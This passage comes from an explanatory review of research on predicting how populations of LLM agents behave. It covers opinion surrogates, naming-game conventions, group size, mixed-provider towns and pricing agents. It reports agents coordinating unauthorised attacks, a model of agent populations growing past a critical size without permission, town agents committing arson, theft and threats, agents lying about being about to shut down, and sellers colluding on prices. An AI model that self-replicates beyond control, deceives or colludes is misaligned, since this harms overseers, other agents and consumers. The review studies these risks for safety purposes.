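*D<sub>it</sub>* measures how far the surrogate's probabilities for agent *i* in round *t* are from the true ones. *C<sub>t</sub>* measures how strongly the agents' choices in that round are linked beyond what their shared history explains. The surrogate misses this link because it draws each choice separately. The error in the group forecast is at most the range of the outcome times the square root of half the total error over all agents and rounds.

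The limit is loose because small errors add up. If the surrogate gives a 52 per cent chance whenever the true chance is 50, and the agents' choices are otherwise independent, *D<sub>it</sub>* is about 0.0008. Over 32 agents and eight rounds, *D* comes to 0.205, which allows an error of up to 32 percentage points in the final vote. Improving the surrogate's predictions at each step lowers the limit, but the actual error can still rise below it.

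### Which information improved the forecasts

Itkin reanalysed 9,455 of El and colleagues' runs, excluding 145 with faulty records, and fitted surrogates that used different information. Most of the surrogates left out the agents' profiles and the content of the questions, so their errors don't show how good the original model is. The table gives the surrogates' average results on questions not used to fit them.

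| Information added | Next round | Group forecast | Group forecast on grids, after fitting on random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' current opinions | Better | Better | Unclear |
| Averages of neighbours' opinions instead of sums | Slightly better | Unclear | Worse |
| Opinions from the two previous rounds | Slightly better | Unclear | Unclear |

Neighbours' opinions improved next-round predictions in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test. On new questions, they raised the probability that the surrogate assigned to what an agent actually did by about 16 per cent on average. They improved the group forecast only slightly, by the equivalent of about 1.6 percentage points of the vote. On grids, this benefit was clear only after Itkin added information about profiles and questions. Errors were often still large. For Qwen on mathematics, the forecast average opinion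 was typically wrong by about 25 percentage points of the vote, even with neighbours' opinions included.

For Llama on political statements and grids, adding neighbours' opinions to the surrogate improved next-round predictions but raised the error in the predicted group average from 0.42 to 0.53, on an opinion scale from −1 to +1. A surrogate that ignored other agents entirely had an error of only 0.17, even though its next-round predictions were the worst of the three. Itkin chose this case afterwards because the reversal was so clear, and most of the 16 combinations showed no reversal.

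Surrogates of this kind also ignore the text of messages. In a separate experiment, Itkin took situations from earlier discussions and removed every explanation, leaving only agreement or disagreement. A Gemma model agreed with the statement under discussion about 11 percentage points more often, while a Qwen model's overall rate did not change. The surrogates would give the same forecast for both versions, because the opinions and ties were identical. Gemma's rate changed only in situations taken from Qwen's discussions, so the missing text may matter less in groups that run entirely on Gemma.

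### Twenty-four new statements

Itkin built the surrogates from short discussions of four older statements, and also ran new discussions on topics such as delivery drones and shop returns. In the first test with new statements, adding past opinions made the group forecasts worse for Gemma and better for Qwen. Each agent saw only its own previous answer and message and its neighbours' latest ones, so this difference may not mean that the two models use the past differently.

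To check this, Itkin fixed the surrogates and comparisons in advance and collected 192 more runs on 24 new statements, with 16 or 64 agents and six rounds. For forecasts made from the opening opinions, the uncertainty range for the effect of past opinions now included zero for both models. The earlier contrast may have been specific to the first set of statements, but the new result is too uncertain to show that past opinions have no effect.

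One weakness of the surrogates is that their training runs had only three rounds. Itkin filled in missing earlier opinions with the opening one, so an agent's opinion "two rounds ago" was always the same as its opening opinion, which is a separate input. Shifting any amount of weight between these two inputs would not change any prediction in the training data, but the inputs can differ from the fourth round on. Two surrogates with identical scores for every step could therefore give different forecasts for the rest of the run.

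Forecasts that began after three observed rounds gave clearer results. In these forecasts, using past opinions reduced the average squared error for Qwen in the last three rounds by about 12 per cent. A much simpler surrogate, a two-state model, did far better. It ignores neighbours and uses only two probabilities: the chance that an agent now saying yes will say yes again in the next round, and the chance that an agent now saying no will switch to yes. If these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.30, a group with 60 per cent yes votes moves to 69, 75 and 79 per cent over the next three rounds and eventually settles at 86 per cent.

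Itkin estimated the two probabilities from the three observed rounds of each run. For comparison, the network model kept its old influence strengths but had its overall bias adjusted to the same rounds. For Qwen, the network model's squared error was nearly 11 times that of the two-state model, and even assuming that every agent would keep its third-round opinion gave more accurate predictions than the network model. For Gemma, neither approach had a reliable advantage.

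The two-state model probably did well because it learned how these particular agents were responding to this particular statement, whereas the network model relied on influence strengths from other topics. The comparison therefore doesn't show that neighbours are unimportant. The two-state model also needs the group to run for three rounds first. It can then predict the rest of the discussion with little computation, but it can't predict a group's behaviour from tests of separate agents.

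### Agents that remember

El and colleagues' agents responded only to the latest messages, which suits an Ising model. Deployed agents often remember much more. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) tested the effect of memory on a population of 100 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents. The agents moved around a square area and played the prisoner's dilemma with everyone nearby, earning more from closer neighbours. In each of 500 steps, an agent saw what its neighbours were currently doing, then chose where to move and whether to cooperate. The researchers varied how many past encounters with each neighbour the prompt included.

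| Past encounters remembered | Cooperation, agents with assigned personalities | Cooperation, agents without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

Without memory, agents with personalities gathered in large, stable, cooperative groups. When they remembered one encounter, groups kept forming and collapsing, and when they remembered three, the agents scattered and almost all of them cheated. Hishiki and colleagues did not fit an Ising model, but a rule measured on the agents without memory would predict about 90 per cent cooperation for agents that remember three encounters, which cooperate only 8 per cent of the time. Movement is a further problem, because the ties in an Ising model stay fixed, while these agents could walk away from one another.

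Fitting a new rule for each length of memory would solve only part of the problem, because two agents with identical neighbours may act differently if one remembers being cheated. The rule would also need past encounters as inputs. The agents' assigned personalities matter too. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that agents with distrustful personalities start the cheating and that memory then spreads the distrust. Without personalities, the decline is much smaller because Gemini tends to cooperate, although that result comes from only three runs per setting.

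The agents' written reasons also became more negative as memory grew. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average tone of sentences about the past fell from 0.60 without memory to −0.24 with memory of three encounters. The decline was already visible in the first 30 steps, which Hishiki and colleagues take as evidence that the negativity comes from how the model processes longer histories. But half the agents began by cheating, so longer histories also gave the others more bad experiences to mention.

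More memory doesn't always reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), agents without memory rarely cooperated in several games, and remembering two rounds sharply increased cooperation in most models. Longer histories then reduced it, although some models cooperated more than 95 per cent of the time in certain games whatever the length. Hishiki and colleagues' agents cooperated more without memory, perhaps because their game let them see what their neighbours were doing and avoid cheats. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) describes a similar trade-off among agents trying to settle on a shared convention. A short memory lets them adapt quickly but makes them vulnerable to chance events, while a long one makes them steadier but preserves outdated information.

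## How outcomes change with the number of agents

El and colleagues studied discussions among 32 agents, whereas Meta's Muse alone has more than 10 million accounts. Small groups often behave differently from large ones, even when every agent follows the same rule in both, so a forecaster who wants to use laboratory results has to know whether they hold for larger groups.

### The naming game

The naming game is a standard way to study how a group comes to share a convention, such as a word or a greeting. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play it. In each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ, and each then learns what the other chose. An agent's prompt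 contains its last five encounters but no mention of a wider group, so no agent has a reason to aim for general agreement.

Groups of 24 agents with ten letters to choose from still settled on a single letter without a leader. With three of the four models, this happened within 15 rounds, where a round is as many encounters as there are agents. Groups of 200 needed about as many rounds as smaller ones.

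Some letters won far more often than others, though each should win equally often if agents had no preference among them. This happened even with models that showed no preference when asked for a first choice. In the clearest case, which had only two letters, Q and M, most groups settled on M, although none of the four models reliably favoured either letter in its first move.

| Model | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to replace Q | Committed agents needed to replace M |
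|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 by giving single agents different histories. In its first move, an agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time. After one failure it nearly always switched to its partner's letter, whether that was M or Q. By the third encounter it no longer treated the two letters equally, and the difference was largest after two failures. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose M 55 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, an unbiased agent would have chosen M 45 per cent of the time, but this one chose it 85 per cent of the time. Across all histories, the chance of M at the third encounter was 56 per cent, and every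 success with M made M more likely later. The bias was therefore present in the single agent, but it appeared only after earlier rounds of play, which a test of first moves leaves out.

The last two columns of the table show how firmly a convention holds. The researchers started with a group that had agreed on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. One committed agent in 48 was enough to switch Llama 3 groups from Q to M, while Llama 2 groups kept M until two-thirds of the agents were committed to Q. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25 per cent. Because the researchers tested each model at only one group size, these results don't show whether the tipping point depends on the number of committed agents or on their share of the group.

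### From two agents to ten thousand

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) ran the game with groups of two to about 10,000 agents. Querying a language model for every move would have cost too much, so they measured the probability that an agent would choose each word in every possible memory state, then used these probabilities to simulate the groups. With two words and a memory of five encounters, there are only 1,365 states: one empty memory, four possible memories of one encounter, 16 of two, and so on up to 1,024 of five. The simulations closely matched direct runs with the language models.

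Researchers tested four models on eleven pairs of words, chosen because they tend to bring out bias. In groups of 24 agents, interaction could strengthen a single agent's preference, create one where none had existed, or reverse it. All four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", yet the Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while the GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

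As groups grew, one of the two words won more often, until it won every time. GPT-4o starts out neutral between "White" and "African", but "African" won in 60 per cent of groups of three, 72 per cent of groups of ten, 98 per cent of groups of 100 and virtually all groups of 1,000. The rise was not linear, since a straight line through the first two results would reach 100 per cent at about 26 agents. The critical size, above which the result is certain, was two for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

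Group size can also change which word is likely to win. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay". The group's preference switches to "gay" only when there are at least six agents, so someone who tested groups of five would predict the wrong word for every larger group.

For very large groups, mean-field theory predicts the outcome without a simulation. Let *x<sub>k</sub>* be the share of agents in memory state *k*, and let *P<sub>k</sub>*(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*. Then

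d*x<sub>k</sub>*/d*t* = −*x<sub>k</sub>* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x<sub>i</sub>* *x<sub>j</sub>* *P<sub>k</sub>*(*i*, *j*)

The first term counts the agents that leave state *k* and the second those that enter it. The population usually settles into full agreement on one of the two words, provided that this agreement is stable, meaning that a few agents who deviate soon return to the agreed word. For most combinations of model and word pair, agreement is stable either on the favoured word only or on either word. When it is stable on either word, the population's starting point determines which one it adopts. Since every agent starts with an empty memory, all large groups follow nearly the same path to the same word.

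The theory also explains the exceptions. Large groups of Llama agents often failed to agree on "less" or "more", and under the equation agreement on either one is unstable. The theory is less useful below the critical size, where chance decides some runs and a forecaster has to simulate them. But both methods use the same table of one agent's responses, so that table can be used to predict the behaviour of groups of any size.

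This is the most successful forecast from one agent to a large population in the naming-game studies, but it relies on favourable conditions. All the agents run on one model, any agent can meet any other, and each agent has only two possible actions. Flint and colleagues also tried a version in which agents gave short written reasons for their choices. The favoured word still won more often as groups grew, but they have not yet established whether reversals also occur in that version.

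### Why chance counts for less in larger groups

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, derives a formula for how a slight preference comes to outweigh chance. In this version of the game, agents earn no points. One agent says a label, and the listener shifts its own probabilities a fraction *a* of the way towards what it heard. In a small group, a few chance choices early on can sway everyone, and the agents then repeat them back to one another. In a large group, chance choices tend to cancel out, while even a tiny preference pushes all the agents in the same direction.

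Suppose a preference multiplies the odds that a speaker says a certain label by *e<sup>b</sup>*. The chance that a group of *N* agents settles on that label is then approximately

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*Nb*/*a*</sup>)

A preference too small for any ordinary test to detect can determine what a large population does. If *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.01, an agent with no other reason to choose says the favoured label 50.25 per cent of the time. That label wins in about 60 per cent of groups of eight, 98 per cent of groups of 80 and practically every group of 800. A researcher would need about 160,000 answers from a single agent to measure this 0.25-point preference with a standard error half its size.

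Tanaka found this pattern with GPT-4o agents that chose between the names "Dog" and "Cat". Groups of eight sometimes settled on one and sometimes on the other, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". Agreement among agents is therefore poor evidence that they reasoned their way to an answer, since it may come from luck in a small group or a trivial quirk in a large one.

The effect of group size on the time needed to agree is less consistent across versions of the game. In Tanaka's theory and in experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of rounds rose roughly in proportion to group size. In the version with points, it rose much more slowly, perhaps because agents that lose points for a mismatch switch almost at once.

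### When each agent sees the whole group

In the naming game, an agent's prompt looks the same whether the group has ten members or 10,000. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), the prompt grows with the group because it lists every other agent's current choice between two meaningless labels. Each agent reads the list and picks a label for itself. It has no memory and gets no reward for agreeing.

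Let *m* be the average opinion, from −1 if everyone chooses the second label to +1 if everyone chooses the first. For nine of the ten models tested, the chance that an agent chooses the first label was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)]

where *β* is the "majority force", the strength of the pull towards the more popular label. This is the Ising model with only friendly ties, with influence and temperature combined into one number. As in that model, the group stays divided if *β* is below 1.

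Complete agreement takes a stronger pull. When *β* is well above 1, the share of dissenters at any moment is about *e*<sup>−2*β*</sup>. At *β* = 2 that is 1.8 per cent, or about one agent in a group of 50 and 18 in a group of 1,000. A single dissenter will soon switch and leave everyone in agreement, but 18 will almost never switch at the same time. The group therefore agrees quickly only if the expected number of dissenters is about one or fewer, which requires *β* to be at least about ½ ln *N*, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below this threshold, the time to reach complete agreement grows exponentially with the size of the group.

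For most models, *β* also fell as the list grew longer, just as an agent's response to a post depended on how many accounts it followed. The pull therefore weakens as groups grow, even though larger groups need a stronger one to agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement breaks down at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never agreed even in groups of 50. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the limits may be higher for current models.

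The models could usually identify the majority, so an inability to count does not explain its weaker pull. When asked for the more common letter in a nearly balanced list of 501, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76 per cent, although GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly followed majorities at all. The wording of the prompt made more difference. Two of five versions gave Llama 3 70B a very different response curve, so a breakdown size measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

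Researchers can't use a value of *β* measured in a group of ten to predict how a group of 1,000 will behave. But because these agents have no memory, researchers could measure the right value without running all 1,000, by showing a single agent made-up lists of 999 other agents' choices.

Larger groups agreed more predictably in the naming game but often failed to agree here. When agents do agree, the outcome may still be bad. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that two follow-up studies found signs that majority-following can lead models to wrong answers and unsafe values. De Marzo told ScienceAlert (*1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*) that such shifts have tipping points, and that removing the cause of a shift does not simply reverse it.

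### Agents that build on one another's work

Each agent added to a shared project is also another source of conflicts. In the game-building trials mentioned earlier, Anthropic varied group size from 10 to 80 agents and gave each group 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers recorded the share of the agents' proposed changes that ended up in the main version of the game.

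That share fell as the groups grew, and fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose agents often abandoned changes that conflicted with one another. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents, which may help explain why size matters so much. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 80 agents form 3,160, so if they all edit the same files, eight times as many agents have about 70 times as many chances to conflict.

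Newer models mostly kept to their own files, so the decline measured on Sonnet 4.6 would have been a poor predictor of how its successors performed. Changing the organisation had little effect, whether Anthropic let the agents form their own teams, prescribed the types of team, or put one agent in charge as chief executive. All the groups produced bad games, so the share of completed changes indicates how well the agents coordinated but not the quality of their work.

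Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes research in which two models working together performed worse than one alone. But in a study by Zhan and colleagues on reproducing software, a task that divides easily, success rates kept rising with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. A forecaster therefore has to measure the effect of adding agents separately for each kind of task.

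### Populations that can grow

In all these experiments, the researchers set the number of agents. *Ecology of AI Agents*, by Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka, examines what would happen if agents could increase their own numbers without permission. As one reason for concern, it cites the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents used a shared message board inside OpenAI's systems to coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations. The earlier example of a population that needs about 67 members to sustain itself was a simplified version of the paper's model.

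In the full model, *N* agents make one joint attempt to expand in each interval of length *τ*. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), and a success adds *κ* new agents for each existing one. Over the same interval, a fraction *μ* of the agents shut down, run out of resources or lose their access. The expected growth is

*τ* d*N*/d*t* = *N*[*κp*(*N*) − *μ*]

The population grows when *p*(*N*) is above *μ*/*κ* and shrinks when *p*(*N*) is below it. As in the earlier example, there is a critical size only if agents collaborate, which makes *p*(*N*) rise with *N*.

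Crawley and Tanaka derive a curve for *p*(*N*) by treating each attempt as a search through many possible sequences of steps, which the agents divide among themselves. If a test with *N*<sub>0</sub> agents gives a success rate of *p*<sub>0</sub>, then

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)(*N*/*N*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−*g*</sup>

The collaboration gain *g* measures how much extra agents help. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2<sup>−*g*</sup>. Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *μ*/*κ* gives the critical size:

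*N*<sub>crit</sub> = *N*<sub>0</sub>[(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − *μ*/*κ*)]<sup>1/*g*</sup>

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, growth requires a success rate of 20 per cent, and *g* is 0.035. The critical size is then 16 × (0.9/0.8)<sup>1/0.035</sup>, or about 463. The table also uses invented values of 0.5 for *κ* and 0.1 for *μ*, which give the required 20 per cent.

| Agents | Chance of success | Expected additions | Expected losses | Net change |
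|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 7.8 | 10 | −2.2 |
| 463 | 20.0% | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 111 | 100 | +11 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 1,408 | 1,000 | +408 |

The agents in the last row are no more capable than those in the first. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents, or even 100, would see the population die out.

The result depends on several assumptions:

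- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
- A success adds agents in proportion to the existing population, and computing power doesn't run short.
- Each agent is equally likely to be lost whatever the size of the population, although a large one might be easier to detect.
- Useful work rises in proportion to the number of agents, because they search in different places and share what they find.
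- Each additional level of search solves the same fraction of the remaining cases, but the cost of searching multiplies with every level.
- Additions after a success outnumber losses, so that *κ* is greater than *μ*. Otherwise no population can grow.

The assumption about useful work is especially doubtful, given what happened to the older models in Anthropic's trials. The effort of coordinating can limit or cancel the benefit of extra agents, as Kim, Gu and colleagues argue in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). Crawley and Tanaka therefore tried other assumptions with the same numbers. If work rises more slowly than the number of agents, the critical size in one case increases from 463 to about 1,700. If a shared bottleneck caps the total work, the critical size is about 550, but with a slightly lower collaboration gain no population would grow. If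 crowding eventually reduces the total work, only populations of between about 760 and 2,600 agents grow.

### Enlarging a population in stages

Crawley and Tanaka propose enlarging populations step by step, which they call "population pacing". Developers would run the tests in a controlled environment, measure the success rate and the rates of addition and loss, and keep deployed populations below the estimated critical size.

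The estimate is very sensitive to the collaboration gain, *g*. Crawley and Tanaka fitted *g* to OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a security benchmark and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much the model reasoned. That benchmark doesn't test whether agents can increase their number, but if *g* were as uncertain in the example, the critical size could be anywhere from about 90 to 1,800. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, far more than in any published security test.

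Increasing the number of agents in small steps is safer but harder to learn from. In the example, going from 16 agents to 32 raises the success rate only from 10 to 12.2 per cent, and a laboratory would need about 1,700 attempts at each size for that difference to be twice its standard error. Larger steps produce clearer differences but are more likely to overshoot the critical size. A laboratory using a controlled environment may also misjudge how quickly outside defenders would shut agents down, and that speed affects *μ* and therefore the critical size.

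Developers would have to repeat the measurements for every new model. If a new model raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10 to 15 per cent and nothing else changed, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 90, and a population of 200 that had been shrinking would begin to grow.

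## What happens when agents from different providers are mixed

Most of the experiments so far used copies of one model, but the agents that meet in real markets run on several. The simplest forecast for a mixed population, one whose agents run on different models, is a weighted average. If a share *x<sub>i</sub>* of the agents run on model *i*, and a population made up entirely of that model produces the outcome *a<sub>i</sub>*, the forecast is

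Σ *x<sub>i</sub>* *a<sub>i</sub>*

The forecast works if each agent acts as it would among agents of its own kind. If agents react to which other agents are around them, the forecast can be wrong in either direction.

### Emergence AI's five towns

In spring 2026 the company Emergence AI built five virtual towns with ten agents each and ran them for up to 15 days. The agents could visit more than 40 places, pass laws by vote and use over 120 tools. Some tools let them punch, steal or commit arson, although the rules forbade these acts. Agents lost energy constantly and died if it ran out, and recharging cost credits. Every town had the same ten roles, but four towns each ran on a different model and the fifth mixed all four.

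Emergence AI's May 2026 report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, lists 683 crimes for the town running only on Gemini 3 Flash, 183 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 2 for GPT-5 Mini, none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 352 for the town that mixed the models. The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two GPT agents and two Claude agents, according to the company's longer paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). Weighted by those shares, the single-model towns average 260 crimes, so mixing seems to have made things worse, but by less than the unweighted average of 217 would suggest.

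Crime totals also depend on how long the agents lived. Everyone in the Grok town was dead after about four days, and everyone in the GPT town within seven. The Grok and Gemini towns both had about 46 crimes a day, so the large gap between their totals is almost entirely due to the Grok agents dying early. The mixed town lost seven of its ten agents, and its crime count levelled off after about 11 days.

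Counting violations per action avoids this problem and reverses the result. Akkil and colleagues trace 237 violations in the mixed town to particular agents, fewer than the company's 352. They also give each model's violation rate in its own town and in the mixed town. If every model had kept the rate from its own town, the agents' actions in the mixed town would have produced about 385 violations.

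| Measure | Forecast from the uniform towns | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Total crimes, equal shares | 217 | 352 |
| Total crimes, actual shares | 260 | 352 |
| Violations, from rates per action | About 385 | 237 |
| Agents alive at the end | 5 | 3 |

So the mixed town was about a third worse than the average of its parts by one reasonable measure and more than a third better by another. Some of its other results could not come from any weighted average of the uniform towns. Its agents published 360 posts, while no uniform town had more than 281. They gave one another 4.4 credits per agent per day, compared with 1.4 in the Gemini town and 0.8 in the Claude town, the only uniform towns with survivors.

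### Claude agents among strangers

Claude agents broke the rules only in the mixed town. According to the logs, one Claude agent, Kade, committed all three violations after a Gemini agent called Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the public library. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent in the town broke no rules. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, but Kade's behaviour looks more like retaliation than like adopting a new norm.

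Three violations are also too few to rule out chance. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town. At the mixed town's rate, Kade would commit an average of 1.3 violations in the Claude town, and none about a quarter of the time. The nine other agents in the Claude town also committed no violations, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But nobody burned their homes either, and that could explain their record.

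Grok agents changed far more, and for the better. Violations made up 4.6 per cent of their actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. The trouble in the all-Grok town started within hours, when one agent punched another, which immediately hit back. In the mixed town, Grok agents may simply have had fewer partners that would hit back.

Lying followed a different pattern from violence. When Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the town's accounts, they found the most confirmed lies in the Claude town, where agents with credits to spare told others that they had none and were about to shut down. In the mixed town, Claude agents told none of the 12 confirmed lies. But the lies in the Claude town came from only a few episodes, so the two Claude agents in the mixed town might well have told none by chance.

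Emergence AI ran each town several times and found the same general pattern, but the figures come from one run per town. In the mixed town's run, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations, while the third committed three. Each role in the mixed town also went to only one model, so the effects of model and role can't be separated. If total violations varied between runs with a standard deviation of 100, which is a guess, 16 runs of each town would reduce the standard error of its average to 25. One run is enough to show that a Claude agent sometimes breaks rules in a mixed town, but not to estimate how much mixing raises the risk.

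### Beliefs in mixed groups

Experiments are much easier to repeat when agents only have to state a belief. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) put 48 agents on a network and had them judge statements such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma". In each of ten rounds, an agent learned how many of its neighbours agreed, disagreed or were unsure, and then judged the statement again. In some groups, every agent ran on the same general-purpose Llama 3 model. Other groups also included up to 14 specialist versions, fine-tuned on subjects such as medicine, chemistry or computer security.

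Savcisens and colleagues released an early version of the study, with 1,280 runs, in July 2026. In that version, simple models that assumed agents mostly stick to their beliefs reproduced the outcome in uniform groups but not in mixed ones. The later version, with 2,560 runs, found only a difference of degree between the two. The table shows how closely simulated agreement matched real agreement when the simulation used only an agent's own current belief, and when it also used the current balance of beliefs in the whole group.

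| Group | Own belief only | Own belief and the group's balance |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same role | 92% | 98% |
| Same model, different roles | 79–82% | 95–96% |
| Different models | 73–76% | 92–93% |

Even when all agents ran on the same model, giving them different roles, such as "chemist", cost the simplest predictive model much of its accuracy. Given the group's balance of beliefs, the simulation performed well even for mixed groups, without information about which agent ran on which model. That information improved only the predictions of individual agents' beliefs. Mixed groups also moved further towards agreement, by 17 to 19 percentage points compared with at most 4 in uniform groups, although uniform groups usually had little room to move because they began close to full agreement.

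In their mixed-group experiment, El and colleagues gave each of 32 personas to one GPT-5.6 Sol agent and one DeepSeek V4 Flash agent, put all 64 agents on a single network and fitted one version of the Ising model to all of them. On new questions, it predicted the next round with 82 per cent accuracy for political statements and 80 per cent for mathematics, on the measure where predicting no change scores 50. Its accuracy on mathematics was 84 per cent for the DeepSeek agents and 75 per cent for the GPT agents. For whole runs on mathematics, the simpler version that used only the group's average opinion did better, with 71 per cent against 67.

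Neither study tests whether a mixed group's behaviour can be predicted from how its agents behave separately, because the researchers fitted their models to discussions in the mixed groups. The results show that mixed groups follow regular rules, but someone who had tested GPT agents and DeepSeek agents only separately would still have to guess how strongly each responds to the other.

### Pricing agents that differ

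Copies of one model can keep prices high without communicating, as the earlier pricing experiments showed. In theory, sellers that differ from one another should find this harder. Each seller weighs a one-off gain from undercutting against lower profits afterwards, as in the earlier calculation of when cheating pays. Suppose a seller earns 0.20 per period while everyone keeps the price high, 0.34 in the period when it undercuts and 0.08 in every later period. If it values next period's profit at *δ* times this period's, keeping the price high pays when *δ* is at least 0.14/0.26, or 0.54. Three sellers with *δ* = 0.9 and one with *δ* = 0.3 average 0.75, well above the threshold, but the fourth will still undercut, so the outcome here depends on the least patient seller rather than the average.

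*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how differences between agents affect collusion, using agents based on the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to care about long-run profit charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10 per cent when one of the two was told to care only about the present, and to 7 per cent when one agent could see less of its rival's past prices than the other could. Keppo and colleagues conclude that such differences make collusion fragile.

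The first of these results, though, is close to the average of the two uniform pairs. Two short-sighted agents charged roughly the competitive price, so that average is 11 per cent, and the mixed pair came to 10. Mixing reduced collusion because it replaced a patient agent with a short-sighted one. Judging the other result in the same way would require the price that two agents charge when both lack the data.

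Differences in ability did not prevent collusion. A model with 32 billion parameters and one with 14 billion charged 21 per cent above the competitive price, though they took longer to get there. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed. When a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, which learns prices by trial and error, prices were only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level.

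Real markets offer some evidence too. A study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues found that in places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. If margins with one adopter had been the average of those with none and those with two, they would have risen by about half as much as when both adopted.

### Four providers in one market

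Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran the most direct test, with the cheapest current models from four providers. Each market had four sellers, which saw the last 20 rounds of prices and could not communicate. Lee tried all four uniform markets, all six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with a seller on each model. Each of the 11 ran 20 times for 200 rounds. The measure of collusion is

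Δ = (*π* − *π<sub>n</sub>*) / (*π<sub>m</sub>* − *π<sub>n</sub>*)

where *π* is the sellers' average profit, *π<sub>n</sub>* the competitive profit and *π<sub>m</sub>* the profit they would earn by acting as a single monopoly. Uniform Claude markets scored 79 per cent, Gemini markets 72, DeepSeek markets 24 and GPT markets zero or less. The GPT sellers were not competing hard. They let their prices drift so high that customers stopped buying.

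Overall, the mixed markets were no more or less collusive than the uniform ones, but individual models had opposite effects. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the uniform markets of the models in them, because Gemini opened with the highest price and the others stayed near it. Markets that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down. Only the market with all four models was clearly less collusive than the average uniform market. Lee also describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Opposite effects could have averaged out there too.

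Whether prices settled depended on the least stable seller. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices from settling, whichever model the others used. Averaging the models' individual behaviour would also miss this, because it would predict that prices in a half-GPT market would partly settle.

Gemini raised the price but gained less from it than any other model except GPT. In Lee's market, a seller charging 2.00 sells 22 per cent more than one charging 2.05, and earns 16 per cent more even with its lower margin. Gemini held the high price while Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less, and once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. A consistent ranking would make forecasting easier, but if coin tosses decided the six comparisons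 between pairs of models, they would also produce one 24 times in 64, so this ranking isn't strong evidence of a general rule.

### Predicting a community from its pairs

Ecologists have long had to predict communities of interacting species. One method is to measure every pair of species and calculate the community from the results. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* species, so eight species have 28 pairs, but they can form 247 different communities of two or more species. Testing only the pairs therefore saves a great deal of work if the method works.

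The standard equations for the calculation are named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed them in the 1920s. Let *N<sub>i</sub>* be the size of species *i*, *r<sub>i</sub>* its growth rate when rare, and *K<sub>i</sub>* the size it reaches alone. Then

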